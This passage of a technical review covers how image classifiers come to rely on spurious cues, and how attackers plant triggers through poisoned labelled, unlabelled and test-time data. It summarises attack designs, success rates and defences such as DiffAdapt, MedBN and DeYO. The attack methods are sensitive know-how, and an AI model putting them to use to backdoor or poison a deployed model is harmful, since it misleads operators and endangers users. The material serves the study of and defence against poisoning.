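Here $\beta_Z$ and $\beta_C$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and $2p-1$ is the same factor as in the first steps of gradient descent. If the cue matches the label on 95% of the examples, it needs to be just over 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and at 75% it needs to be twice as strong. When the condition holds, the model at first tends to misclassify the examples that contradict the cue.

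The condition is hard to use as a forecast because Fazla and Hashemi don't define a way to measure the two strengths. Their proof also relies on a linearized approximation of a network and doesn't cover the end of training. But they observed the same order in a real network. As a ResNet-50 learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, they recorded its average output for landbirds on land when given the whole picture, only the bird, or only the background. The output for the background settled much earlier than the output for the bird.

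### Regularization and simple cues

Many training procedures include regularization, a penalty on large weights that usually improves accuracy on new data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that regularization can also lead a model to rely on a cue. They study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, in a setting where the true label depends only on the core feature and some noise. To measure reliance on the cue, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one, for example by pasting a truck over a boat in front of a blue background, and test whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

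Without a penalty, and with enough data, the model on average learns nothing from the cue. The penalty changes this because two small weights cost less than one large one when the cost is the sum of their squares. A two-feature calculation based on their formula illustrates the effect. The label equals a perfect core feature, and the cue agrees with it 95% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.9:

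| Effective penalty | Weight of the core feature | Weight of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A very large penalty shrinks all the weights, and Bombari and Mondelli's measure of reliance falls back towards zero. But a classifier's decision depends only on the sign of the score, so this fall doesn't mean that the classifier relies less on the cue. In the table, the cue's weight keeps rising as a share of the core feature's as the penalty grows.

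Operators normally choose the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out local data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, this value lies in the range where reliance on the cue is positive and still rising with the penalty. The cue helps to predict local labels when they are noisy, so careful tuning on local data favours using it.

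Bombari and Mondelli also define a cue as "simple" if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with a background whose pixels all change together from blue to grey. In a test on 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks, they mathematically scrambled the background so that its variation spread over more directions. The model relied less on the background the more they scrambled it.

Removing the penalty doesn't reliably stop a neural network from relying on the cue. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network with almost no penalty, it still did so. They explain this with a random-features model, in which a very wide first layer has fixed random weights and only the last layer learns. They prove that such a model behaves like penalized linear regression even without an added penalty, and that the strength of this hidden penalty depends on the type of neuron. This is consistent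 with geometric skew, where the preference for small weights also favors using the cue.

### Optimizer and learning rate

An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight updates. Plain SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss responds to that weight. Adam, a common alternative, divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move further than they would under SGD. This could help a network learn features that produce only a weak signal at first.

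Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that networks trained with Adam rely less on simple cues than networks trained with SGD. In one test, the network had to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Every 0 in the training images had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. With the colours swapped, the network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and the one trained with Adam got 86%.

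Adam also did better than SGD on harder tests, but it was still highly susceptible to the spurious cue. Vasudeva and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. In the group of images where each model did worst, SGD reached 0.81% accuracy and Adam 14.17%. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on two standard image datasets and two text datasets with known spurious cues.

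The learning rate matters too. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that larger learning rates reduce reliance on cues in many kinds of network and dataset, as long as training remains stable. In their explanation, the network learns the cue first, and large steps quickly make it very confident. It then makes confident mistakes on the examples that contradict the cue, which the loss penalizes heavily.

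Suppose 2.5% of the examples contradict the cue, as in two of their datasets, and the network follows the cue everywhere. The contradicting examples make up about 10% of the total loss when the network's score in favour of its answer is 1, and about 95% when the score is 5. At a score of 5, the updates therefore come almost entirely from these few examples.

According to both studies, an operator can change how much a model relies on a cue without changing the data. Their learning-rate results are also compatible. Vasudeva and colleagues used much smaller rates for Adam than for SGD in some experiments, but Adam rescales its steps, so the two optimizers' rates are not comparable. Barsbey and colleagues found the same benefit from larger rates when they used Adam.

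The explanations differ in a way that matters for planted cues. Barsbey and colleagues' mechanism needs examples that contradict the cue, so it cannot help if every image from the new site has a matching billboard. Adam's advantage doesn't seem to need them, since the coloured patches matched the label on every training image. Even so, reversing the patches still left Adam wrong on 14% of the images in a very easy task, so changing the optimizer is at best a partial defence. (How the learning rate affects the fading of a backdoor that is already in the model is a separate matter.)

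### What is particular to fine-tuning

Most of these results concern networks that start from random weights. A fine-tuned model starts with weights that already respond to the core feature, which should give that feature an advantage over the cue. Whether the advantage is large enough depends on how badly the shift has damaged that response.

Suppose the model in the worked example learned a core feature that was right 99% of the time and gave it a weight of 4.60. The first push on the cue's weight is proportional to the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. If the core feature is still right 99% of the time in the new setting, that average is about 0.02, so the push towards the cue is very small. If the core feature is now right only 80% of the time, the average is 0.21 and the push is about ten times as strong. Almost all of it comes from the images that the model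 now gets wrong, which are the reason for retraining.

Retraining can also teach the model to read the core feature properly in its new surroundings. Clean retraining did this in the traffic-light experiment, so the lamps were still readable. With billboards in place, however, the model can correct its errors by learning either the lamp or the billboard. If it learns the billboard faster, few errors remain from which to learn the lamp, much as the cue reduces the updates that would teach the XOR rule. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have measured it in that experiment.

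The new data often come from a single place, too. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a hidden common cause, such as location or time, can affect both which objects appear and what surrounds them. In the paper's example, every red admiral butterfly in an insect dataset sits on flowers. A large, varied image collection would probably include red admirals on walls and bare ground, which would weaken flowers as a cue, but a small local dataset may have no such exceptions.

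Fine-tuning can weaken old features as well as add new ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that a network's internal features mix many properties of an image, so adapting to one new dataset changes most of the weights and damages knowledge that was useful elsewhere. Earlier studies they cite found that fine-tuning large pretrained models often raises accuracy on the new data but lowers it on other kinds of image. This work predates 2025 and concerns general robustness more than planted cues.

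Fine-tuning is usually short, so it may end before a rare cue has gained much weight. But if the cue is common and easy to learn, training may end after the model has learned the cue and before it has learned from the exceptions. The theory on skew and learning speed suggests that the second case is more likely for a conspicuous cue that appears throughout the new data, though none of the proofs above covers a model that starts from pretrained weights. In the closest experiment, Barsbey and colleagues started from a network pretrained on a large image collection and again found less reliance on cues at larger learning rates.

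### Updating all the layers or only the last ones

An operator who retrains only the last layer keeps the network's features fixed and changes only the weight each one gets. The theory of linear classifiers applies most directly to this case because the last layer is a linear classifier. The random-features model also does, because it has a frozen first layer with a trainable layer on top.

Such an update can use any cue that the frozen layers already pick up, as the face-recognition backdoors showed, but it cannot learn to detect a pattern that does not affect the frozen features. It cannot learn a new core feature either. If the lamps in the second town look so different that the frozen layers no longer distinguish red from green, a matching billboard may be the only useful feature available, and freezing the early layers then makes the model more dependent on it.

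Vasudeva and colleagues trained whole networks on images of digits and vehicles, then retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 0.81% to 71.04% with SGD and from 14.17% to 84.66% with Adam. The networks had already learned to recognize the vehicles reasonably well, but their last layers had given the digits far more weight.

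If fitting the last layer to balanced data can recover a neglected core feature, fitting it to data from a street full of billboards should be able to make the model neglect a core feature that the network still represents. This damage is easier to undo than damage from full fine-tuning, because the frozen features remain intact and the operator can restore the old last layer. An operator might need full fine-tuning after a large shift, because it can teach the network to recognize the lamps again, but it can also build new features for the billboards and weaken the old ones for the lamps.

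## Adaptation without labels: how the model's own guesses bind the cue

Labelling photographs from a new site takes time and money, so operators often adapt a model to unlabelled ones. In the traffic-light experiment, people labelled every lamp with its true state, and the model learned to rely on the billboards because they matched those labels. Without labels, the training signal comes from the model's own predictions, so a cue gains weight if it appears in images that the model already assigns to one class.

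### Learning from unlabelled images

An operator can adapt a model offline, by collecting a set of images and training on it before deploying the new model. In test-time adaptation, a form of online learning, the model instead updates on each batch of users' queries as it arrives. Both approaches use the same few techniques and often combine them.

The simplest way to adapt a model without labels is to train it on pseudo-labels. If the model gives an image a probability of 0.7 for "mug" and 0.3 for "bottle", the pseudo-label is "mug", and the next update raises its probability above 0.7.

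Entropy minimization does much the same without choosing a label. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for 90% against 10%, and 0.06 for 99% against 1%. Training to reduce it pushes predictions towards certainty, whether or not they are right.

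A model can also adapt through its normalization statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each internal signal $z$:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the signal's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed model uses the mean and variance from its original training data, while an adapting model recalculates them from the new images, which can cancel a change such as an overall darkening. TENT, a test-time method that Cong, He and colleagues (2023) describe in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, recalculates both statistics for every batch. Among the model's weights, it adjusts only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, using entropy minimization.

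### How predictions confirm a cue

Suppose a model sorts photographs of office objects, and every mug at the new site carries the same sticker. The model recognizes 70 of 100 mugs and misclassifies the other 30 as various other objects. Training on these guesses links the sticker to "mug" 70 times and to any other class only a few times. Once the sticker counts in favour of "mug", the model also recognizes some of the mugs it had missed, and in the next round those images strengthen the link. Accuracy rises, but the model may now classify a bottle with the sticker as a mug.

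For two classes, the effect of one update is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the model's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the first class. Entropy minimization changes the weight of a feature with value $v$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, a\, p(1-p)\, v$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since $p(1-p)$ is always positive, the update strengthens whatever supports the current guess.

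The worked example for labelled retraining comes out differently under this rule. There, the core feature was right on 80% of the new images and the cue on 95%, and the cue ended up with more than twice the core feature's weight. Now suppose the core feature starts with its weight of 1.39 and the cue with none. The model's first guesses simply follow the core feature, and the cue agrees with them on

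$$0.80\times0.95 + 0.20\times0.05 = 77\%$$

of the images. The cue therefore gains weight from the first update. But if both features have the same numerical size, a calculation of the later updates shows that the cue never overtakes the core feature. It doesn't do so at twice the size either. At three times the size it does, and the model then follows the cue whenever the two disagree. Local accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, so the adaptation looks like a success.

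The model's earlier training thus gives some protection that labelled retraining lacks. A planted cue can overcome this protection only if it registers strongly or appears on images in which the core feature is faint.

### Poisoning the unlabelled data

*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) describes an attack on domain adaptation that adds poisoned examples to the labelled data from the original setting. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024), Sheng, Liang and colleagues instead poisoned the unlabelled data from the new setting, and they believe they were the first to do so.

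Their attacker supplies the photographs but has no access to the original model and doesn't know which adaptation method the operator will use. The attacker adds a trigger, like the sticker on the mugs, only to images of the target class and releases the set without labels. As in clean-label poisoning, nothing in the data is false.

Sheng and colleagues used two triggers. The "blended" trigger is a faint Hello Kitty picture mixed into the photograph. The "perturbation" trigger is a patch of noise calculated to push a separately trained network towards the target class. They chose both because a pretrained network is likely to pick up patterns that already resemble meaningful features, which matters when the training signal is weak.

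The researchers attacked two offline adaptation methods, SHOT and NRC. SHOT combines pseudo-labels with a loss that rewards predictions that are confident for each image but varied across the set. NRC encourages the model to assign the same class to images with similar internal representations. This could help a trigger spread, because images that share a conspicuous pattern may have similar representations.

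The experiments covered three collections of photographs and drawings: Office (31 classes), OfficeHome (65) and miniDomainNet (40). Each task adapted a ResNet-50 from one kind of image to another, such as from online product pictures to webcam shots. Sheng and colleagues used 80% of the new images for adaptation and kept 20% for testing. The table gives percentages averaged over the tasks, for ordinary adaptation and for adaptation with their defence, DiffAdapt.

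| Dataset and trigger | Method | Attack success | Attack success with DiffAdapt | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with DiffAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, blended | SHOT | 47.8 | 30.1 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Office, blended | NRC | 77.7 | 31.7 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Office, perturbation | SHOT | 81.6 | 15.4 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Office, perturbation | NRC | 57.6 | 6.0 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| OfficeHome, blended | SHOT | 80.8 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 68.1 |
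| OfficeHome, blended | NRC | 86.9 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| OfficeHome, perturbation | SHOT | 75.8 | 2.6 | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| OfficeHome, perturbation | NRC | 48.6 | 1.7 | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| miniDomainNet, blended | SHOT | 45.2 | 19.3 | 78.8 | 75.3 |
| miniDomainNet, blended | NRC | 50.3 | 32.0 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| miniDomainNet, perturbation | SHOT | 77.5 | 20.2 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| miniDomainNet, perturbation | NRC | 51.4 | 14.5 | 80.2 | 77.9 |

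On Office, accuracy was 74.5% before adaptation. Adaptation on clean data raised it to 85.7% with SHOT and 87.0% with NRC, while adaptation on data with the blended trigger raised it to 85.4% and 86.1%, respectively. An operator who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The attacker doesn't need true labels either. Sheng and colleagues also used CLIP, a publicly available image-recognition model, to choose which images would carry the trigger. With SHOT and the perturbation trigger on OfficeHome, this attack succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% when the attacker knew the labels. The attacker without labels could also poison images from outside the target class that CLIP classified as similar to it. These extra images, or their ambiguity, may explain the higher success rate.

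These results are less conclusive for the perturbation trigger than for the blended one. A pattern designed to push one network towards a class can have some effect on another, unpoisoned network. The main results don't include a success rate for the same trigger on a cleanly adapted model, so it isn't clear how much of the 81.6% comes from the poisoning. Sheng and colleagues expect the pattern to work less well on the original model, since such patterns often transfer poorly between different kinds of network. In most of the experiments, the attacker also controlled the whole unlabelled dataset. Success rose with the poisoning rate, although on OfficeHome the target class made up only about 2.5% of the images.

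### DiffAdapt: weighting images by their sensitivity to noise

DiffAdapt relies on the idea that a poisoned image gives the model two reasons for the same answer, the object and the trigger. Random noise should therefore change the prediction less than it would for an ordinary image. The operator first adapts the model as usual, which produces a model $f$ that may have a backdoor. The operator then adds noise $\epsilon$ to every image $x_i$ and measures how much the prediction changes:

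$$\delta_i = \lVert f(x_i+\epsilon) - f(x_i) \rVert$$

Next, the operator averages $\delta$ over all images with the same pseudo-label and weights each image in that group by the average. The operator then adapts the original model again with the weighted loss. If predictions of "mug" change by 0.05 on average and those of other classes by 0.25, each image pseudo-labeled "mug" counts a fifth as much as other images in the second round.

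DiffAdapt weights whole classes, so it doesn't have to identify individual poisoned images. But it also reduces the influence of clean images in the suspect class, and a class may resist noise simply because it is easy to recognize.

DiffAdapt's protection depends heavily on the trigger. With the perturbation trigger, attack success rates fell to between 1.7% and 20.2%. With the blended trigger on OfficeHome, they stayed above 66%, offering little protection. In that setting, when the model was adapted with SHOT, an older defence that removes the most active neurons lowered the rate slightly further, to 63.3%, but reduced accuracy more. Across the table, DiffAdapt lowers accuracy by 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and it doubles the computation.

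A set of billboards like the one in the traffic-light experiment would probably be harder for DiffAdapt to handle than a single trigger. If every state of the light has its own picture, all the classes have a second source of evidence, and their sensitivity to noise may fall together. The weights would then be roughly equal, so the second round would resemble the first. Sheng and colleagues tested only one target class at a time.

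### Queries that change other people's answers

Sheng and colleagues note that online adaptation updates the model only slightly, which makes a backdoor harder to implant. But in test-time adaptation, one user's queries can change another user's result. This happens when a layer recalculates its mean and variance from a batch, because the answer for each image then depends on all the others in that batch.

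Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attacker adds manipulated images to a batch so that the model misclassifies somebody else's unaltered image. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults, the model gave the attacker's chosen label over 92% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

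In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues designed the images to act through the normalization statistics and ignored the small change in the learned weights, so the error is immediate. If a method recalculates the statistics for every batch, the images' effect on them disappears with the next batch, but changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay in the model.

Cong and colleagues aimed to cause lasting damage. Their attacker cannot see the model's weights or its answers, and prepares the poisoned images on a substitute model. The main target was TTT, a method that keeps training the early layers on an artificial task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. Ten poisoned images reduced its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. None of the four defences they tried solved the problem. The attack lowers accuracy in general, but it has no trigger that would let the attacker choose when errors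 occur.

### The reassessment under realistic limits

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that both studies assumed the attacker had too much knowledge and access. An outsider would not normally see other customers' queries or the current weights of a model that keeps changing on a company's servers, and could not send all the poisoned images before adaptation starts. The attacker in their study knows only the original model and the answers to the attacker's own queries, and the poisoned queries arrive among everyone else's.

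Under these limits, the 2023 attacks lost most of their effect. On CIFAR10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, the average error across seven adaptation methods was 18.28% without an attack. An adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised it to 20.05%, and one based on Cong and colleagues' attack raised it to 21.73%. These figures measure errors across other users' images, while the 92% figure concerns one chosen image, so they don't directly contradict it.

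Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks under the same limits. The next table shows each adaptation method's highest error across the seven attacks they compared, with poisoned queries spread evenly over the stream. Without adaptation, the error would have been 43.81%.

| Adaptation method | Error without an attack | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% |
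| RPL | 21.00% | 72.40% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 45.20% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 34.00% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 19.12% |

An operator who used TENT would have been much better off not adapting at all, while CoTTA and ROID kept almost all the benefit of adapting. TENT and RPL learn from every query without filtering. CoTTA and ROID keep a moving average of the weights, so a single bad batch has little influence. Su and colleagues concluded that test-time adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That seems fair for the better methods but not for the simple ones.

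### Replacing the mean with the median

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the mean in the normalization statistics with the median. An attacker can shift a mean as far as they like with a single extreme value. In the batch 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, changing the 5 to 1,000 raises the mean from 3 to 202 but leaves the median at 3. Park and colleagues prove that malicious values can shift the median only by a limited amount as long as they make up less than half of the batch.

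MedBN therefore subtracts the median instead of the mean. It still calculates the spread as an average of squared distances from the median, so extreme values keep some influence. A version that used medians throughout gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy.

Park and colleagues tested MedBN against an attacker who knows the model, the defence and the whole batch. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 on CIFAR10-C, targeted attacks on TENT succeeded 72.36% of the time with ordinary normalization and 18.36% with MedBN. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in 200, MedBN reduced the success rate from 91.47% to 0.44%. For a method that adapts only the normalization statistics, MedBN also raised the error without an attack, from 14.92% to 15.19% on CIFAR10-C and from 66.62% to 69.55% on ImageNet-C.

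They also compared a single poisoned batch with poison in every batch. Targeted attacks on TENT did about equally well either way, at 72.36% and 74.18%, which suggests that they depend much more on the current batch than on earlier ones. For attacks on overall accuracy, TENT's error rose from 28.13% with one poisoned batch to 35.70% with poison throughout. Accumulated damage cannot explain all of this increase, because error also rose from 31.02% to 35.30% for the method that adapts only the statistics, which should carry nothing over between batches.

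### Triggers during test-time adaptation

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that is closer to a backdoor. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to any image with a trigger, either a patch or a wave pattern, and to treat other images normally. The trigger could be a physical object that a victim's camera happens to record. The attacker sends separate manipulated queries to the same service and doesn't see other users' queries.

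On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded on 79–96% of triggered images, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attacker's queries, the same triggers produced the chosen label less than 4% of the time. On ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded on 88–97% of triggered images. The overall mix of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so an operator without labels would see little cause for concern.

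MedBN hardly helped, since the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low rates that Park and colleagues reported, because their target images were unaltered, whereas here the victim's image carries the trigger. CoTTA's moving average of the weights reduced success to about 13%, but when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the manipulated images, success rose to about 41%. Discarding uncertain images failed too, because the attacker's images produced more confident predictions than ordinary images did.

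Nguyen and Nguyen measured success while the attacker's and victim's images were in the same batch. To show a lasting backdoor, an experimenter would have to stop the attacker's queries, let the model process ordinary batches and then show it the trigger again. Sheng and colleagues came much closer to this by testing triggers on held-out images after adaptation had finished. So far, the evidence that adaptation without labels can install a lasting trigger comes from offline adaptation, while test-time attacks have mainly shown errors that require the attacker to keep participating.

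### Confident predictions based on a cue

Many adaptation methods learn only from confident predictions, assuming these are usually right. A spurious cue can make that assumption false. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) examined the combination of bird and background on which the model did worst in the waterbird photographs. Within that group, accuracy was lowest for the quarter of predictions with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident ones. When the model was confidently wrong, it tended to rely on the background. Existing adaptation methods reduced accuracy in the worst group compared with no adaptation.

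They also give a condition for when learning from an image does harm. In a linear model with two classes, let $v(x)$ be the image's features, $\hat{y}$ the model's guess ($+1$ or $-1$), and $\bar{v}_{+}$ and $\bar{v}_{-}$ the average features of the two true classes in the new data. An update on this image brings the two classes' average scores closer together if

$$\hat{y}\,v(x)\cdot(\bar{v}_{+}-\bar{v}_{-}) < 0$$

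Suppose the core feature is on average 0.4 higher in the positive class, while a cue that has reversed is 0.6 lower. If an image has a core value of 0.3 and a cue value of 0.9, and the model guesses $+1$, multiplying each value by its class difference and adding the results gives $0.12-0.54=-0.42$. Because the sum is negative, training on the image does harm, however confident the model is.

Their remedy, DeYO, distorts the shape of the object, for example by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them. If the model's confidence in its guess falls sharply, the guess probably depended on shape, and DeYO gives the image more weight. On digits whose colour misleads the model, DeYO was the only method they tested that did better than random guessing in the worst group.

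*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) later listed spurious correlations among the complications that standard test-time settings leave out. DualTTA, from *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), improved on DeYO's average accuracy by 4.54% on the coloured digits and 1.37% on the waterbirds.

All these tests concern a cue from the original training data that fails in the new setting, whereas a planted cue fails only after adaptation. DeYO's check may not catch a planted cue, because shuffling the patches of a street scene breaks up both a billboard's picture and the traffic light, and a drop in confidence wouldn't show which one the model had relied on.

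## How long a planted cue lasts: poisoning over a series of updates

Operators who retrain a model usually do so more than once. Each update can strengthen a planted cue if the attacker poisons the new data too, or weaken or remove it if the new data is clean.

### What a stream of data offers an attacker

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier that updates its weights after every example. In what they call the semi-online setting, the operator uses only the model that exists at the end of the stream. In the fully online setting, the model is in use throughout, so errors along the way count too. If $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ examples and $f(w)$ for the error rate of a classifier with weights $w$, the attacker tries to maximize

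$$f(w_T)\ \text{(semi-online)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)\ \text{(fully online)}$$

by altering at most $K$ of the $T$ examples. Periodic retraining falls between the two, since the model from each update stays in use until the next.

The position of poisoned examples in a stream matters because each update slightly shrinks the effect of earlier ones. In one test, the learning rate was a constant 0.005 and the penalty on large weights had strength 0.4. The penalty alone therefore multiplied any earlier change by $1-0.005\times0.4=0.998$ at each step, leaving about 45% of the first example's effect after 400 examples. With a constant rate, the strongest attacks on the final model mostly altered examples near the end. When the learning rate fell quickly, the first few examples caused the biggest changes, so the attacks concentrated on those and did more harm. Against a model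 in constant use, the best strategy was often to alter a block of early examples and then occasional later ones to maintain the effect.

This attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including data that have not yet arrived. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption and treated poisoning as a control problem. At each step the attacker sees the current model $\theta_t$ and the next example $z_t$, and replaces the example with an altered one, $a_t$, at a cost of

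$$g_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{change}}(z_t, a_t)$$

Here $g_{\text{goal}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{change}}$ measures how much the attacker altered the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimize their weighted total over time, with later steps counting slightly less. Because future data are unknown, the attacker estimates them from the examples seen so far, plans many steps ahead, makes only the first planned change, and then plans again.

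In a small clustering task, the total penalty the attacker tries to minimize was 3,643 without an attack and 3,372 for an attacker who considered only the current step. Planning reduced it to 1,265, almost the same as the 1,256 for an attacker who knew the future data. The planner altered the early examples heavily and then needed only small changes to hold the model in place. On real data, planning matched the attacker who knew the future data on seven of the ten datasets, those where it could look 80 steps ahead.

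The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who misjudges the data distribution by $\varepsilon$ pays at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

more than one who knows it, where $C$ is the largest possible cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later costs. With the value they used, $\gamma=0.99$, this exceeds the largest possible total cost unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01, so for a rougher estimate the bound rules nothing out.

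### When someone else writes the labels

An attacker who controls only the inputs has fewer options. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed this case for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Each update adds a positive multiple of $y\,x$ to the weights, where $x$ is the input and $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, is its label. The attacker can therefore move the weights only by positive combinations of the available $y\,x$. If honest labelling rules out the direction the attacker needs, no number of poisoned examples will produce the target model. If the attacker can submit examples of any small size whose $y\,x$ points exactly in that direction, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

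Applying this to a planted cue shows what honest labels can and cannot prevent. Suppose the core feature always equals the label and the cue is $+B$ or $-B$, as in the four-point task described earlier. With a correct label,

$$y\,x = (1,\ \pm B)$$

so every update raises the core feature's weight and moves the cue's weight by $B$ times as much, up or down. The attacker cannot make the classifier unlearn the core feature. But a cue that always matches the label still gains weight at every update, so honest labels don't stop an attack like the one with the billboards.

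The same study also tests a more realistic version of the fully online attacker. This attacker sees only the data that have arrived so far and can insert examples only at fixed points in the stream, as someone who controls one of several data sources might. Filters that discarded unusual examples worked well against this attacker when the classes were easy to separate, but less well otherwise.

### Damage that appears in a single step

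Operators can watch a model's accuracy and stop training when it falls. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that keeps accuracy nearly steady until one update ruins the model. It exploits the way one training step affects performance on other data. After a step with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch $S$, the loss on held-out data $V$ changes by approximately

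$$-\eta\,\nabla L_V(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_S(\theta)$$

where the two gradients are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Normally they point in similar directions, so training on the batch also reduces the loss on held-out data. The attacker slightly alters many earlier batches so that accuracy holds up while, for one particular later batch, the gradients come to point in opposite directions. Training on that batch then raises the held-out loss, even if the batch itself is clean.

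In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model was still 82.09% accurate after 1,000 steps of preparation. One further step on a clean batch reduced its accuracy to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Those figures come from experiments that capped the size of each update. In the simulations of online learning, the final step caused a much smaller drop, of about 3 to 12 percentage points. The attacker also needs to know the model's current weights and adjust every batch to them, which an attacker who can only put objects in front of a camera cannot do.

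Pang and colleagues call the final batch a "trigger", but it is training data rather than an input to the model in use. These streaming attacks lowered accuracy or pushed the weights towards a chosen target. None installed a backdoor, although Zhang and colleagues list one among the goals their method could pursue. The attacks show that an attacker can spread the poisoning over many updates and that an accuracy check after each update may come too late.

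### Measuring how long a backdoor survives

Li and colleagues asked how long a backdoor keeps working if an attacker plants it once and every later update uses clean data. They define the backdoor's survivability as the largest number of clean updates over which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%. They followed each backdoor for up to 14 clean updates. If the success rate were 90% after the first clean update, 70% after the second and 45% after the third, the survivability would be 2.

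A trigger can have a survivability of zero and still work some of the time. One that succeeds 40% of the time gets the same score as one that never succeeds, and 40% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Li and colleagues also give a theory of why clean training should remove a backdoor. Let $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ be the weights that minimize the loss on clean data, and $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ the weights that minimize the mixed loss when a share $\alpha$ of the data carries the trigger. The distance between the two models satisfies

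$$\lVert \theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_{\text{clean}})\rVert}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{trigger}}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient in the numerator measures how strongly the triggered examples pull on a clean model. The constants $\sigma_{\text{trigger}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the minimum curvatures of the two losses, and higher curvature keeps the poisoned model closer to the clean one. If the pull is 5, both curvatures are 1 and a tenth of the data is poisoned, the models are at most 0.5 apart.

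Their theorem then counts the steps of clean fine-tuning needed to bring the poisoned model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one:

$$N = \frac{\alpha\,M_{\text{trigger}}}{\varepsilon\,\big(\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{trigger}}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Here $M_{\text{trigger}}$ limits how quickly the gradient of the trigger loss can change as the weights change. If the two curvatures are equal, doubling the poisoned share or halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of steps. The theorem uses a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_{\text{clean}}\,t)$ at step $t$, which starts high and falls.

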